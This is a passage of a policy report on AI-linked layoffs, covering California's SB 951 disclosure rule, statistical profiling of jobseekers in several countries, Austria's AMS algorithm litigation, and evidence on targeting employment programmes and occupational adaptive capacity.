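New York's count of zero and Challenger's count of 55,000 cover different places and kinds of layoff, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Executives who announce cuts are partly addressing investors, to whom "we are adopting AI" sounds better than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak". Giving the same answer on an official form doesn't impress investors and might attract regulators' attention or bad publicity. So the Challenger count probably includes cuts that had little to do with AI, and New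 York's form probably misses some that did. Hyman and colleagues were also cautious about announcements. For their check, they used company statements and press coverage to look for employers whose cuts were plausibly linked to AI adoption and not to general cost-cutting.

California will soon adopt a stricter version of New York's question about AI. Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September 2026, and KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2027. Employers that already have to file a Cal-WARN notice will have to include information about AI if the job losses result, wholly or in substantial part, from AI or other automated technology replacing or automating jobs. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law doesn't change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, so an insurer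 that dismisses 20 clerks still won't have to file a notice.

In June the bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or automation, as Thomson Reuters (2026) reported. Legislators later widened it to layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The Chamber also argues that "substantial part" is so vague that it will lead to years of litigation, as Focal News' *California's New AI Layoff Disclosure Law Takes Effect Jan. 1* (2026) reports.

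The Chamber has a point about the vagueness. An insurer might install claims-handling software, lose a large client in the same quarter and dismiss 80 clerks. Its managers may not know how many clerks they would have kept if the client had stayed. But layoffs seldom have a single cause, so the June wording would have let this insurer, and nearly every other employer, leave AI out of the notice. The vaguer wording is better for a state that wants to learn from the answers, though guidance with worked examples would help employers apply it consistently.

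California's Employment Development Department estimated that an earlier version of SB 951 would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, and doubted that the necessary changes to computer systems could be ready by January, according to the California Legislature's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026).

Once employers start filing notices that cite AI, EDD could test whether the stated reasons are accurate. It could match each notice to later claims by the employer's former workers, as Hyman and colleagues did for their six firms, and compare these claimants with those from similar firms that gave other reasons. If the firms that cite AI laid off mainly clerks and programmers, while the others laid off a cross-section of their staff, employers are probably telling the truth. If the two groups of claimants look alike, the state should give the stated reason little weight when deciding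 whom to help.

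## Predicting which jobseekers will stay unemployed

Some dismissed clerks find work within weeks of registering as unemployed, while others are still looking a year later. The public employment service can't interview them all at length in the first week. Many agencies therefore use profiling, which predicts each jobseeker's chance of staying unemployed, to decide whom to see first and how much help to offer.

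### From registration to category

*Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) compares the models used in OECD countries. It groups their inputs into personal characteristics such as age, readiness for work (education, experience, health, care duties), motivation, and local job opportunities. Most agencies take these from records they already hold, and some add a questionnaire. Australia's questionnaire has up to 49 questions, and a World Bank list of its inputs includes access to transport, stability of residence and disclosed criminal convictions. The Flemish agency also records how often jobseekers click on vacancies on its website, as a rough sign of how hard they are looking.

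The agency then fits a model to past jobseekers, whose outcomes it knows. The usual method is logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a person and converts the sum into a probability. With invented weights:

s = −2.2 + 0.8 (if over 50) + 0.9 (if unemployed in the past two years)
probability of long-term unemployment = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A 42-year-old with no recent unemployment has a sum of −2.2 and a probability of 10%. A 55-year-old who was out of work last year has a sum of −0.5 and a probability of 38%.

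A decision tree instead splits past jobseekers into groups using a series of questions, such as whether they are over 50. A new jobseeker's predicted risk is the rate of long-term unemployment in the group that matches her answers. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the records. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. Both can pick up combinations of characteristics that a simple regression misses, but they are harder to explain to a caseworker. They may not be worth using, since research by the British and Flemish authorities found that the choice of method made little difference to accuracy.

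A cut-off turns the probability into a category. With a cut-off of 30%, the 42-year-old is low-risk and the 55-year-old is high-risk. Countries differ in what they show staff. Dutch caseworkers work with a score from 0 to 100, while a Swiss pilot showed them a chart of each person's risk compared with that of all jobseekers. Denmark shares the full results with both caseworkers and jobseekers. The OECD's *Profiling tools for early identification of jobseekers who need extra support* (2018) mentions the concern that sharing a bad score will discourage people.

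### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 new jobseekers will become long-term unemployed. A model correctly flags 60% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other 850.

| | Stay unemployed | Find work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 170 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 680 | 740 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 260 flagged people (35%) will stay unemployed. False positives outnumber them because nearly six times as many people will find work as won't, so even a modest error rate in the larger group produces many mistakes. The model is still useful, since only 15% of people picked at random would stay unemployed.

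The model's accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people it classifies correctly, is 77%. A model that flagged nobody would be useless, yet it would be 85% accurate. The accuracy figures that Desiere and colleagues collected therefore need careful reading, especially as the countries predict different outcomes.

| Country | Outcome predicted | Method | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Three months' work within 7 months, or six months' work within 24 | Logistic regression | 80–85% |
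| Belgium (Flanders) | More than 6 months unemployed | Random forest | 67% |
| Denmark | More than 26 weeks unemployed | Decision tree | Over 60% |
| Ireland | Finding a job within 12 months | Probit, a close relative of logistic regression | 70–86% |
| Netherlands | 12 months unemployed | Logistic regression | 70% |

These figures don't show that Austria's model is better than the Flemish one. Its outcomes may simply be easier to predict.

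In *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023) used official German records of 643,690 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2016, of which 15.2% lasted more than a year. They trained four models on spells from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on those from 2016. Gradient boosting did best. The table shows its results per 1,000 spells, of which about 128 became long-term.

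| Cut-off | True cases found | False positives | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the riskiest 10% | 37 | 63 | 91 |
| Flag the riskiest 25% | 74 | 176 | 54 |

Moving the cut-off from 10% to 25% finds twice as many true cases, but only a quarter of the extra 150 people flagged are true cases. Flagging them may still be worthwhile if the help offered is a half-hour interview, but probably not if it is a nine-month course, so an agency could sensibly use different cut-offs for different kinds of help.

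Another measure, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who becomes long-term unemployed has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. The German models achieved between 69% and 77% in tests on successive years, similar to models used elsewhere.

Models with similar accuracy can flag different people. When a random forest and a gradient boosting model each flagged the riskiest 10% of jobseekers, about 21 of every 100 people on one list were missing from the other. The figure was about 30 for plain logistic regression and a version that shrinks unhelpful weights. The plain version tended to flag older jobseekers at the 10% cut-off and younger ones at 25%. An analyst's technical choice can therefore decide whether someone gets an early interview. Bach and colleagues recommend that agencies document these choices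 and the alternatives they rejected.

The choice of training data had less effect on accuracy. Using only spells from 2015 made the models slightly worse at ranking people overall, but slightly improved some of the regression results at the 10% cut-off.

### Whether caseworkers or jobseekers predict better

In a randomised trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers estimated after the first interview how long each person would be unemployed. They were too optimistic on average and gave too many people a middling estimate of 150 to 200 days. The forecasting model made the same errors to a lesser extent and was right in about 60% of cases. But the data covered only the first 150 days of each spell of unemployment, so the researchers had to estimate how long the longer spells lasted, which probably made the model less accurate.

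The Swedish employment service found that its model identified more of the people at risk than caseworkers did, but also wrongly flagged many more. Counting both kinds of error, the model and the caseworkers did about equally well. Some caseworkers may have looked at the model's results before making their own predictions. Early help could also have kept some correctly flagged people from staying unemployed, so that they were counted as false positives.

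Bach and colleagues cite these two studies as evidence that models predict much better than people. Desiere and colleagues' more cautious reading is better, because a model that flags more people will nearly always find more true cases.

Later German evidence is more favourable to models. Junquera and Kern report in *From rules to forests* that Van den Berg and colleagues (2024) found caseworkers substantially worse than a model at identifying people who would stay unemployed. That research and a separate Spanish study both found that jobseekers' own expectations were a strong predictor. Jobseekers know things that official records leave out, such as whether a former colleague has promised them a job.

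Surveying jobseekers has improved predictions only modestly. A German study from 2014 added expectations, personality, family background and search behaviour to official records. The model fitted significantly better, but its accuracy was still only about 65%. Answers may also become less honest once people learn that pessimistic answers lead to an early interview or that optimistic ones lead to fewer checks.

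### Four ways to use a score

The United States has profiled benefit claimants since the 1990s. A 1993 reform required states to identify those most likely to use up their unemployment benefit and refer them to compulsory re-employment services. States rank claimants by predicted risk and work down the list until the places are full. (Kentucky chose at random among claimants with tied scores, which let researchers test whether the referrals worked.)

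Most state models use only a few inputs, such as occupation, education, benefit history and county, and are not very accurate. In 2007 a federal audit found that most states did not update their models regularly. The system has survived because federal law requires it and because states need a way to ration a fixed number of places. From 2016, states could choose people from a range of scores instead of always starting with the highest.

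The Dutch agency asks new jobseekers to respond online to twenty statements about matters such as their view of returning to work and how they intend to search. About 70% do. When Desiere and colleagues described the tool in 2019, people with the poorest predicted prospects, those scoring below 50 out of 100, got an early face-to-face interview. The others started with online services only. Everyone still unemployed after six months got an interview, which limited the harm to people whose risk the tool had missed. The main weakness is upkeep, because a model based on a questionnaire needs new questions when the old ones stop predicting well, and testing them takes years.

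The Flemish employment agency used to decide when to contact jobseekers based on their age. It aimed to help those under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve, although a 55-year-old was less likely to find work than a young person with the same education. In October 2018 the agency replaced this rule with a random forest that uses hundreds of variables and can update automatically. It now aims to contact everyone within six weeks, starting with those at highest risk of staying unemployed, and caseworkers decide what help to offer.

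*Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) compares the Flemish model with two simpler methods. A lottery classified 50.2% of jobseekers correctly, a simple rule based on education 58%, and the model 66%. The model improves on both but still puts about a third of jobseekers in the wrong group.

Poland used a points system instead of a statistical model. Officials gave people points for their circumstances and for their answers to questions about motivation and readiness for work, and the total put them in one of three profiles. People judged furthest from finding work could join only a narrow range of programmes. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, had to specify which data the system could collect. The government abolished profiling in 2019 instead of passing a law to keep it.

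Points systems can also be poor predictors, because officials choose the weights by judgement. Catalonia's employment service uses such a system, and Junquera and Kern compared its scores with the predictions of models trained on the region's records. Given one person who became long-term unemployed and one who didn't, the official score ranked them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 74% for a random forest.

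### Austria's three groups and five years in court

Austria's employment service, the AMS, began developing its profiling system in 2016 and piloted it from late 2018. The system used ten kinds of information, including age group, gender, nationality group, health, care duties and previous career, to calculate each jobseeker's chances of working over two periods. It classed people as having high prospects if they had more than a 66% chance of working for at least three months in the next seven, and low prospects if they had less than a 25% chance of working for at least six months in the next two years. Everyone else went into a middle group.

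The AMS planned to spend most on the middle group because people with high prospects would probably find work anyway, and it expected expensive programmes to help those with low prospects less. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people with low prospects could still use 90–95% of support measures, but not expensive specialised training.

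The system was due to become compulsory for advisers on 1 January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis. The authority argued that no law clearly allowed this kind of profiling, and that some advisers might simply adopt the calculated result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

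The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020 because advisers would make the final decision. Three years later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled that judgment and sent the case back to the lower court. Earlier in December 2023, the European Court of Justice had ruled in a case about credit scores that a calculated score can itself be a prohibited automated decision if it plays a decisive role in the action that follows. The dispute therefore depended on how much advisers would rely on the score.

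On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. It found that advisers had to interview each person, were trained in factors the system left out (such as debt, housing and motivation), and could correct its result. The software could not undo their corrections, and managers could step in if an adviser accepted every result without thought. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

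The AMS won only after it had deleted all the system's data in autumn 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the system and that one would probably use AI today instead of regression. Because compulsory national use never began, nobody knows how often busy advisers would have overruled the system's result.

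A successor would also have to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. It doesn't name jobseeker profiling, but a tool that controls access to training probably counts as high-risk. The Act exempts some otherwise high-risk systems that only prepare a human decision, but never those that profile individuals, so giving an adviser the final decision would not exempt the tool. High-risk systems need documentation, data checks and human oversight. It is less clear whether a plain logistic regression counts as AI under the Act. *When is a decision automated?* argues that the categories in both laws fit poorly when a system assists officials without replacing them, as most profiling tools do.

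### Whether staff follow the score

Evidence suggests that employment agency staff often distrust profiling. In Catalonia, 45% of caseworkers rated the official score's effectiveness as low or moderate, and they changed the assigned group in 20% of cases. In Sweden, where use is voluntary, experienced caseworkers used the tool less. Switzerland never introduced its tool nationally, partly because caseworkers did not accept it. Australian caseworkers objected that the government kept the model secret.

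Some of this distrust is predictable from the tool's error rate. In the example of 1,000 jobseekers, a caseworker who follows the 26 flagged people will see about 17 of them find work within a year. She may well decide that the tool is useless, although it finds people who will stay unemployed more than twice as well as random selection would. Staff need to know the expected error rate before they start using the tool, or they will judge it by a standard that no model meets.

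Overruling a score helps only if the caseworker has relevant information that the model lacks, such as that a jobseeker has an interview coming up or is about to lose her home. An agency can check whether caseworkers usually have such information by recording every change with a reason and comparing the original and corrected categories with what happened. Without these records, it can't tell whether changes reflect good judgement or prejudice, or whether caseworkers who agree with the model are still considering each case carefully.

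### How past disadvantage affects the score

A model estimates each person's risk from the average outcomes of similar people in the past. If migrants have taken longer to find work, perhaps because employers discriminated against them, the model will tend to give all migrants higher risk scores, including those who would have found a job within a month. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) summarises a Flemish study in which a model wrongly flagged migrants, older people and disabled people as high-risk more often than other jobseekers. The model was more accurate than a simple rule but treated these groups less equally. Raising the cut-off for high risk reduced the inequality.

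Leaving out sensitive characteristics only partly prevents unfair profiling. American law bars states from using age, gender or race in profiling, and Sweden leaves out gender, but education, postcode and career gaps carry much of the same information. The German models did not use nationality, yet at the 25% cut-off the two regressions flagged non-Germans more often than the two tree-based models did. Adding gender and nationality hardly improved accuracy, so in this case leaving them out would have sacrificed little accuracy but also done little for fairness.

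Whether a high risk score harms someone depends on what the agency does with it. Suppose a 52-year-old woman with care duties has a 22% chance of working for six months in the next two years. An agency that sees the people at highest risk first would give her an early interview. Austria's policy would put her in the low group, and she would lose access to the most expensive training unless an adviser moved her up. If women's records and care duties lower their calculated prospects, the first policy would direct help towards women and Austria's would direct some of it away from them, even if both used the same model.

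Austria's model was about 80% accurate for both men and women, but that doesn't guarantee them equal access to help. Critics said the system would give less support to people whom employers had already treated unfairly. The AMS, Austria's public employment service, reasonably countered that help does most good where it changes the outcome, which may be among people with middling scores. But excluding people from a course because of a low score requires separate evidence that the course doesn't work for them.

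Jobseekers do not always welcome more help. Critics cited by the OECD object that being classed as high-risk exposes people to closer checks on their job search. A false positive might therefore mean extra appointments and a higher risk of losing benefits for someone who was about to find work anyway.

Abandoning models would not remove these problems, because caseworkers also judge people by their group, and outsiders have more trouble detecting this in caseworkers than in models. An agency can count a model's errors for each group before using the model, which is a good reason to publish the results.

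### When AI displaces different workers

Profiling models assume that people who will struggle to find work resemble those who struggled in the past. In the German study, age and employment history were the most important predictors. Both suggest a low risk for a 42-year-old payroll clerk who has worked for 20 years without a break, and the hypothetical regression gives her a 10% risk. Her true risk could be much higher if AI has removed most payroll vacancies within commuting distance.

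Suppose 100 such clerks register and 30 of them, not 10, stay unemployed for a year. All 100 have the same low score, so with a cut-off of 30% the model flags none of the 30. Caseworkers would keep focusing on older people with patchy careers, who may still need help but are no longer the only large group that does.

Bach and colleagues could not test this kind of change, because the German economy had no major shock between 2010 and 2016. Junquera and Kern had more informative data from Catalonia. They trained their models on 2017 to 2020, which included the start of the pandemic, and tested them on 2022. Of the unemployment spells that began in 2020, 32.8% became long-term, compared with 16.6% of those that began in 2022. The models predicted 1.7 to 2 times as many long-term cases as occurred.

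The models still ranked people fairly well. A person who became long-term unemployed had a higher score than one who didn't about 75% of the time. Agencies that work down a ranked list would therefore have suffered less than those that use a fixed probability as a cut-off. Junquera and Kern chose a cut-off that would have flagged the riskiest 10% in the earlier data. Their results imply that in 2022 it flagged about 11% with the random forest but 21% with plain logistic regression. With logistic regression, an agency would have flagged about twice as many people as it had budgeted for.

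The random forest's probabilities were much more accurate in a test that excluded programme participants, and Junquera and Kern call its predictions robust. That may be true for changes like the one they studied, in which the overall level of long-term unemployment rose and fell. But AI could also change which jobseekers are most at risk, moving experienced clerks from the bottom of the ranking towards the top. The model's good rankings after the pandemic are weak evidence that it would rank jobseekers well after such a change.

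Retraining the model helps, but slowly. A clerk who registers in January 2027 cannot be recorded as long-term unemployed until January 2028. Even then, the training data will still include several years of older cases in which clerks with steady careers found work quickly. Predicting six months of unemployment, as Flanders does, halves the wait. Training only on recent data reduces the influence of older cases, and the German results suggest that this lowers accuracy only slightly in normal times.

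Adding an AI exposure score to the model could even make its predictions worse. In the unemployment claims that Frank, Ahn and Moro analysed, exposure to large language models was associated with less unemployment. A profiling model trained on data from similar years might therefore lower the clerks' risk scores just as their job prospects were getting worse.

Young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen most clearly, but profiling models have the least data on people who have barely started work. Austria's records were typically incomplete for young people. Its system put everyone under 25 with a low score in the middle group, and Ireland held monthly meetings with all jobseekers under 25, whatever their score. These rules are crude, but they don't require a work history.

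An agency could detect a change sooner by comparing predictions with results for each occupation every few months. If the model predicted that 60% of payroll clerks would be back in work after three months and only 40% are, caseworkers can start seeing all newly unemployed payroll clerks early, whatever their scores, without waiting a year for the model to be updated.

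## Deciding who gets help once risk is known

Interviews cost little, so an agency can offer one to every newly unemployed payroll clerk based on a risk score. Training places are scarcer, and a risk score alone is a poor way to allocate them because it estimates who is likely to stay unemployed, but not who would suffer most from long unemployment or who would benefit from training.

The people least likely to find another job, those who would suffer most without one, and those who would gain most from help can be different people. An engineer of 60 with large savings may have little chance of another job but could manage without one. A single parent with no savings may find work after four months but lose her home in the third month. A young bookkeeper who needs one certificate to get hired might gain more from a course than either of them.

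### Risk and gain

For long-term unemployment, the treatment effect of a programme is

treatment effect = risk without the programme − risk with the programme

A profiling score estimates, at best, a person's risk without the programme. Nobody can observe the same person's risk both with and without the programme, because she either takes a place or doesn't. Researchers therefore estimate the programme's effect by comparing a group of people who have a place with a similar group who don't.

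In an invented example, an agency has 200 places on a course and can fill them from either of two groups.

| Who gets the 200 places | Risk without the course | Risk with the course | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk jobseekers | 60% | 58% | 200 × 0.02 = 4 |
| Middle-risk jobseekers | 30% | 20% | 200 × 0.10 = 20 |

If the agency works down its list from the highest score, it prevents 4 cases of long-term unemployment when it could have prevented 20. The course might do little for the highest-risk group because their main obstacle is poor health, a lack of childcare or employers who won't hire anyone over 60.

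Serving the worst-off can still be right, but on these numbers only if the agency values preventing a case in the highest-risk group at least five times as much as preventing one in the middle group. That weighting can be reasonable. Someone in the highest-risk group who is still unemployed after a year may stay unemployed for another three, while someone in the middle group may find work the next month, yet both count equally in a tally of people out of work at twelve months. Losing a wage also does more harm to people without savings. And if employers have repeatedly turned someone away because of her age or background, it may be fair to help her even when the same money would do more for somebody luckier.

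If a place on the course lowers the risk of the worst-off by only two points, the agency should instead look for something that helps them more, such as a hiring subsidy or treatment for a bad back. Helping the neediest and achieving the most may also conflict less in practice than in this example, depending on who gains from real programmes.

### The Kentucky experiment

In the 1990s, Kentucky's profiling system gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether help does more for people at higher risk. A model predicted how much of their benefit entitlement claimants would use and scored them from 1 to 20, with 20 meaning at least 95%, 19 meaning 90 to 95%, and so on. Each week, local offices selected the highest scorers for compulsory re-employment services. If ten people had the same score and only seven places remained, a lottery decided which seven had to attend.

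*Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) compared people selected by these lotteries with those passed over. Between October 1994 and June 1996, lotteries in 286 groups selected 1,236 people and passed over 745. On average, those selected claimed benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks, received $143 less in benefits and earned $1,054 more in the following year.

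The 2.2-week figure is probably too high, because the $143 saving is less than one week of the average benefit, which was $168. Black and colleagues found signs that the state's records sometimes added the new payments but not the new weeks when people claimed again. But even $143 was far more than the programme's cost to the state, about $12 a person, or $22 with start-up costs (excluding longer training by outside providers).

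Much of the effect came before anyone had attended the compulsory services. A letter about them usually arrived in the third or fourth week of a claim. About 13% of the selected people stopped claiming after the first two weeks, compared with 4% of the others, and this early gap was about three-quarters of the largest gap between the two groups at any point. Most people who went to the first session were then referred to job-search activities that took only four to six hours. Black and colleagues argue that the obligation made claiming less attractive to people who could find work fairly easily, so they went back to work sooner.

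The earnings support this explanation. Selected people earned more in the first six months after claiming, but by the third quarter the difference was no longer statistically significant. They seem to have earned more because they went back to work earlier, not because their jobs paid better. They were also six percentage points more likely to stop claiming and then start again, so some of the jobs they took may not have lasted.

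People with higher risk scores did not benefit consistently more. The researchers divided claimants into four bands by score and found no steady rise in the effect from one band to the next. When they compared the whole range of outcomes in the two groups, the programme seemed to have its largest effect on people who would otherwise have claimed for a moderate time. It had little effect on those who would have used up their benefits, although they were the people the score was designed to find. (This comparison assumes that the programme leaves people in the same order, from shortest claim to longest, which nobody can check.)

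Kentucky's economy was strong at the time, so people who wanted to avoid the services could usually find a job. A similar letter would probably do less for clerks whose occupation is shrinking, because it can't create payroll jobs.

### Estimating who gains

The lotteries tested one package of services, but an agency that offers several programmes needs to know which of them works for which people. *Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2019) estimated this for Flanders, using records of about 60,000 people who lost their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. Its method, a causal forest, resembles the random forests that some agencies use for profiling, but it groups people by their estimated gain from a programme rather than by their risk.

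Flemish caseworkers did not assign training at random, so the estimates are right only if the records include everything that affected both who got training and who found work. Motivation is an obvious worry, because a determined jobseeker may both ask for a course and search harder. As a check, the researchers estimated the effect of training on an earlier spell of unemployment, before anyone had taken the course. Training could not have affected that spell, and they found almost no effect.

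Over 30 months, vocational training lasting less than six months added 3.4 months of work on average. Longer vocational training added one month, and orientation training, which helps people choose an occupation, reduced time in work by 1.4 months. The effects varied widely between groups. Short vocational training added about 1.2 months of work for the group that gained least and 8.0 for the group that gained most, which consisted mainly of recent migrants who spoke little Dutch. Without any programme, the group that gained most would have worked for about 13 of the 30 months, compared with 19 for the group that gained least.

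In Flanders, then, people with the poorest prospects tended to gain more, the opposite of the invented example and of what Austria's employment service assumed. One reason is that people on a course have less time to look for work, which matters little if they were unlikely to find a job soon anyway. *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* (2020) found the same pattern in Switzerland, where jobseekers with fewer opportunities gained more, although the differences in gains were noticeable only in the first six months.

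Flemish caseworkers did not seem to take these differences into account, since their assignments produced about the same results as random ones. The agency judged caseworkers by targets such as having 70% of participants in work within six months of finishing a course. A caseworker can meet such a target by choosing people who would have found a job without the course.

Cockx and colleagues then simulated other ways to fill the same training places, which were enough for about 6% of the unemployed. The table shows the results for people whose assignment changed.

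| Who gets priority for the existing places | Change in time employed | Change in time unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | +0.9% | −0.1% |
| People with the most unemployment in the past ten years | +6.6% | −2.5% |
| People with the worst predicted outcome without a programme | +9.9% | −3.6% |
| People chosen by a simple rule with three levels of questions | +15.0% | −4.2% |
| People chosen by the best rule tested | +19.3% | −8.0% |

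Giving priority to people with the worst predicted outcomes achieved about half the possible gain in employment. Past unemployment was a worse guide, partly because recent migrants, who gained most, had not been in Belgium long enough to build up a record of it.

Because so few people get training, average time in work across the whole region would rise only from 16.1 to 16.4 months out of 30. In the later journal version, Cockx and colleagues put the gain from reassignment at more than one month of employment over 30 months. These gains are also simulated, and a rule that picks the people with the largest estimated gains will tend to pick some whose gains are overestimated. For 39% of people, the estimated effects were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An agency would need to try the rule on a random sample of its jobseekers to find out how much of the gain is real.

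A caseworker can understand the simple rule. It sorts people first by age and country of birth, then by knowledge of Dutch or recent work in Belgium. But an agency may not be allowed to allocate training by country of birth. Cockx and colleagues suggest using the algorithm to find the best rule without any prohibited characteristics, though this would probably reduce the gain.

Better targeting doesn't always help. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to Swiss records from 2014 and 2015, when more than half of the unemployed entered a programme within six months. Moving people between programmes while keeping each programme the same size brought no improvement. Lechner and Smith (2007), however, found that statistical rules did better than Swiss caseworkers.

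Changing the mix of programmes was more promising. Switzerland's temporary wage subsidy tops up the income of people who accept a temporary job paying less than their benefit. Mascolo and colleagues estimate that expanding it could add up to half a month of work per person in the third year. Basic courses, such as job-application training, reduced employment in that year.

The Flemish results also suggest that the choice of programme can matter more than the choice of people. When Cockx and colleagues allowed every training place to become short vocational training under their simple rule, the employment gain for people whose assignment changed rose from 15% to 24%. They had no data on programme costs, so an agency might not be able to afford the change. But an agency should check whether one programme is better for nearly everybody before paying for a model to match people to programmes.

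### A better model or more places

Suppose an agency has decided to help the people at greatest risk. It can reach more of them by improving its model or by helping more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two using a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = extra share of the worst-off reached by adding capacity ÷ extra share reached by improving the model

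The agency should add capacity if the gain from doing so, divided by the gain from improving the model, is greater than the same ratio of their costs. For example, suppose another caseworker would let an agency reach 6% more of its high-risk jobseekers and a new questionnaire would let it reach 2% more. The ratio of gains is 3, so the agency should hire the caseworker unless that costs more than three times as much as the questionnaire.

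Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues first worked out the ratio for a simplified population in which outcomes and errors follow a bell curve. They measured a model's quality by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains. Improving the model was worth most when it explained either almost nothing or almost everything. An agency with no useful information effectively chooses at random, so even a crude model helps a great deal. When R² is nearly 1 and there are just enough places for everyone at risk, a slightly better model can remove the last few mistakes.

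Most real systems are somewhere in between. If R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, and there are no more places than people at risk, adding one percentage point of capacity reaches at least as many of those people as adding one point to R². Extra capacity has the largest advantage when places are very scarce. If 15% of jobseekers are at risk and the agency can help only 5% of jobseekers, even a perfect model would let it reach only a third of those at risk.

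The researchers then tested this on German records, using a model trained on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 to make predictions for those who became unemployed in 2015. Its R² was 0.15, which is typical for such predictions, and about 15% of the unemployment spells became long-term. With a perfect model, the agency would need capacity for only that 15% to reach everyone at risk. With the real one, it would need capacity for about 40%, or 25 percentage points more, to reach three-quarters of them. In an office with 1,000 new jobseekers, that means interviewing about 400 people to reach 113 of the 150 who will become long-term unemployed.

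Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues built a much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on a single sheet of paper. It reached only 1–8% fewer of the people at risk than the more complex model. An agency could make up the difference with some extra interviews, and its staff could see why the tree flagged someone.

Their measure of success treats false positives as harmless, but long or compulsory help may harm people who didn't need it. It also counts a person as a success once the agency has reached her, whether or not the help works. If help lowers the risk of long-term unemployment by two percentage points, as in the invented example, adding 100 places for the highest-risk jobseekers would prevent only two more cases. An agency should therefore find out whether a programme works before expanding it.

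The argument for expanding capacity may also be weaker for workers displaced by AI. If every payroll clerk gets the same low score, even a slightly better model could help a lot. The agency could start by asking each clerk how many suitable vacancies she has found.

### How past help distorts the data

A profiling model is trained on the outcomes of earlier jobseekers, many of whom received help. If the help worked, the model underestimates how much similar jobseekers need it.

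Suppose jobseekers over 55 have a 50% chance of long-term unemployment without help. An agency flags everyone with a risk above 40% and gives them intensive support, which lowers the over-55s' risk to 35%. A few years later, it trains a new model on these records. The new model puts their risk at 35%, so the agency stops flagging them, they lose the support, and their risk goes back to 50%.

This problem would have been extreme in Kentucky's data. The state's local offices had so many places in those years that they selected 48,002 of 57,779 claimants, or 83%. Most records from that time are therefore of people who were told to attend services, and the experiment showed that this requirement shortens claims. A new model trained on those records would have underestimated how long people claim without it.

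Past help can also make risk look too high. Mascolo and colleagues found that all four types of Swiss programme sharply reduced participants' employment just after the programme began, presumably in part because participants had less time to look for work. A model that predicts unemployment over six months could therefore overstate the risk of groups that caseworkers often send on courses.

Leaving programme participants out of the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because those who remain are a selected group. They include people who found work before their course could start and people whom caseworkers judged able to manage alone, so the model would probably underestimate everyone's risk. A better approach is to record who received which help and when, and then predict how each person would have fared without it. Cockx and colleagues predicted this when they gave priority to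 people expected to fare worst without a programme.

Such predictions require comparable people who did not get help. Lotteries like Kentucky's provide a few of them every week without denying a place to anyone with a higher score, so these lotteries are easier to defend in public than a trial that randomises everybody. But they give little evidence about people far above the cut-off, because they all get help.

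### Occupations that could cope with job loss

To prepare before any layoffs, a planner has to work with occupations instead of individual jobseekers. Exposure scores show where AI could change work, but not how much losing their jobs would harm workers. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) measures that harm with an index called adaptive capacity.

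The index has four components. The first is the typical worker's liquid wealth, meaning savings and similar assets minus unsecured debts, excluding homes, businesses and cars. The second is how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones. The third is the density of employment where its workers live, and the fourth is the share of its workers aged 55 or over, with a higher share lowering the score. Manning and Aguirre put the four on a common scale, average them with equal weights and convert the result to a percentile. An occupation at the 75th percentile has more capacity to adapt than the occupations of 75% of workers.

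They compared this index with the middle exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues for 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of American workers. Occupations with higher exposure tend to have higher adaptive capacity (the correlation is 0.50). Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-average capacity. The 6.1 million poorly placed workers, most of them clerical, are in both the most exposed quarter and the bottom quarter for capacity. They make up 4.2% of all workers covered.

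| Occupation | AI exposure | Capacity to adapt (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15 | 157,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
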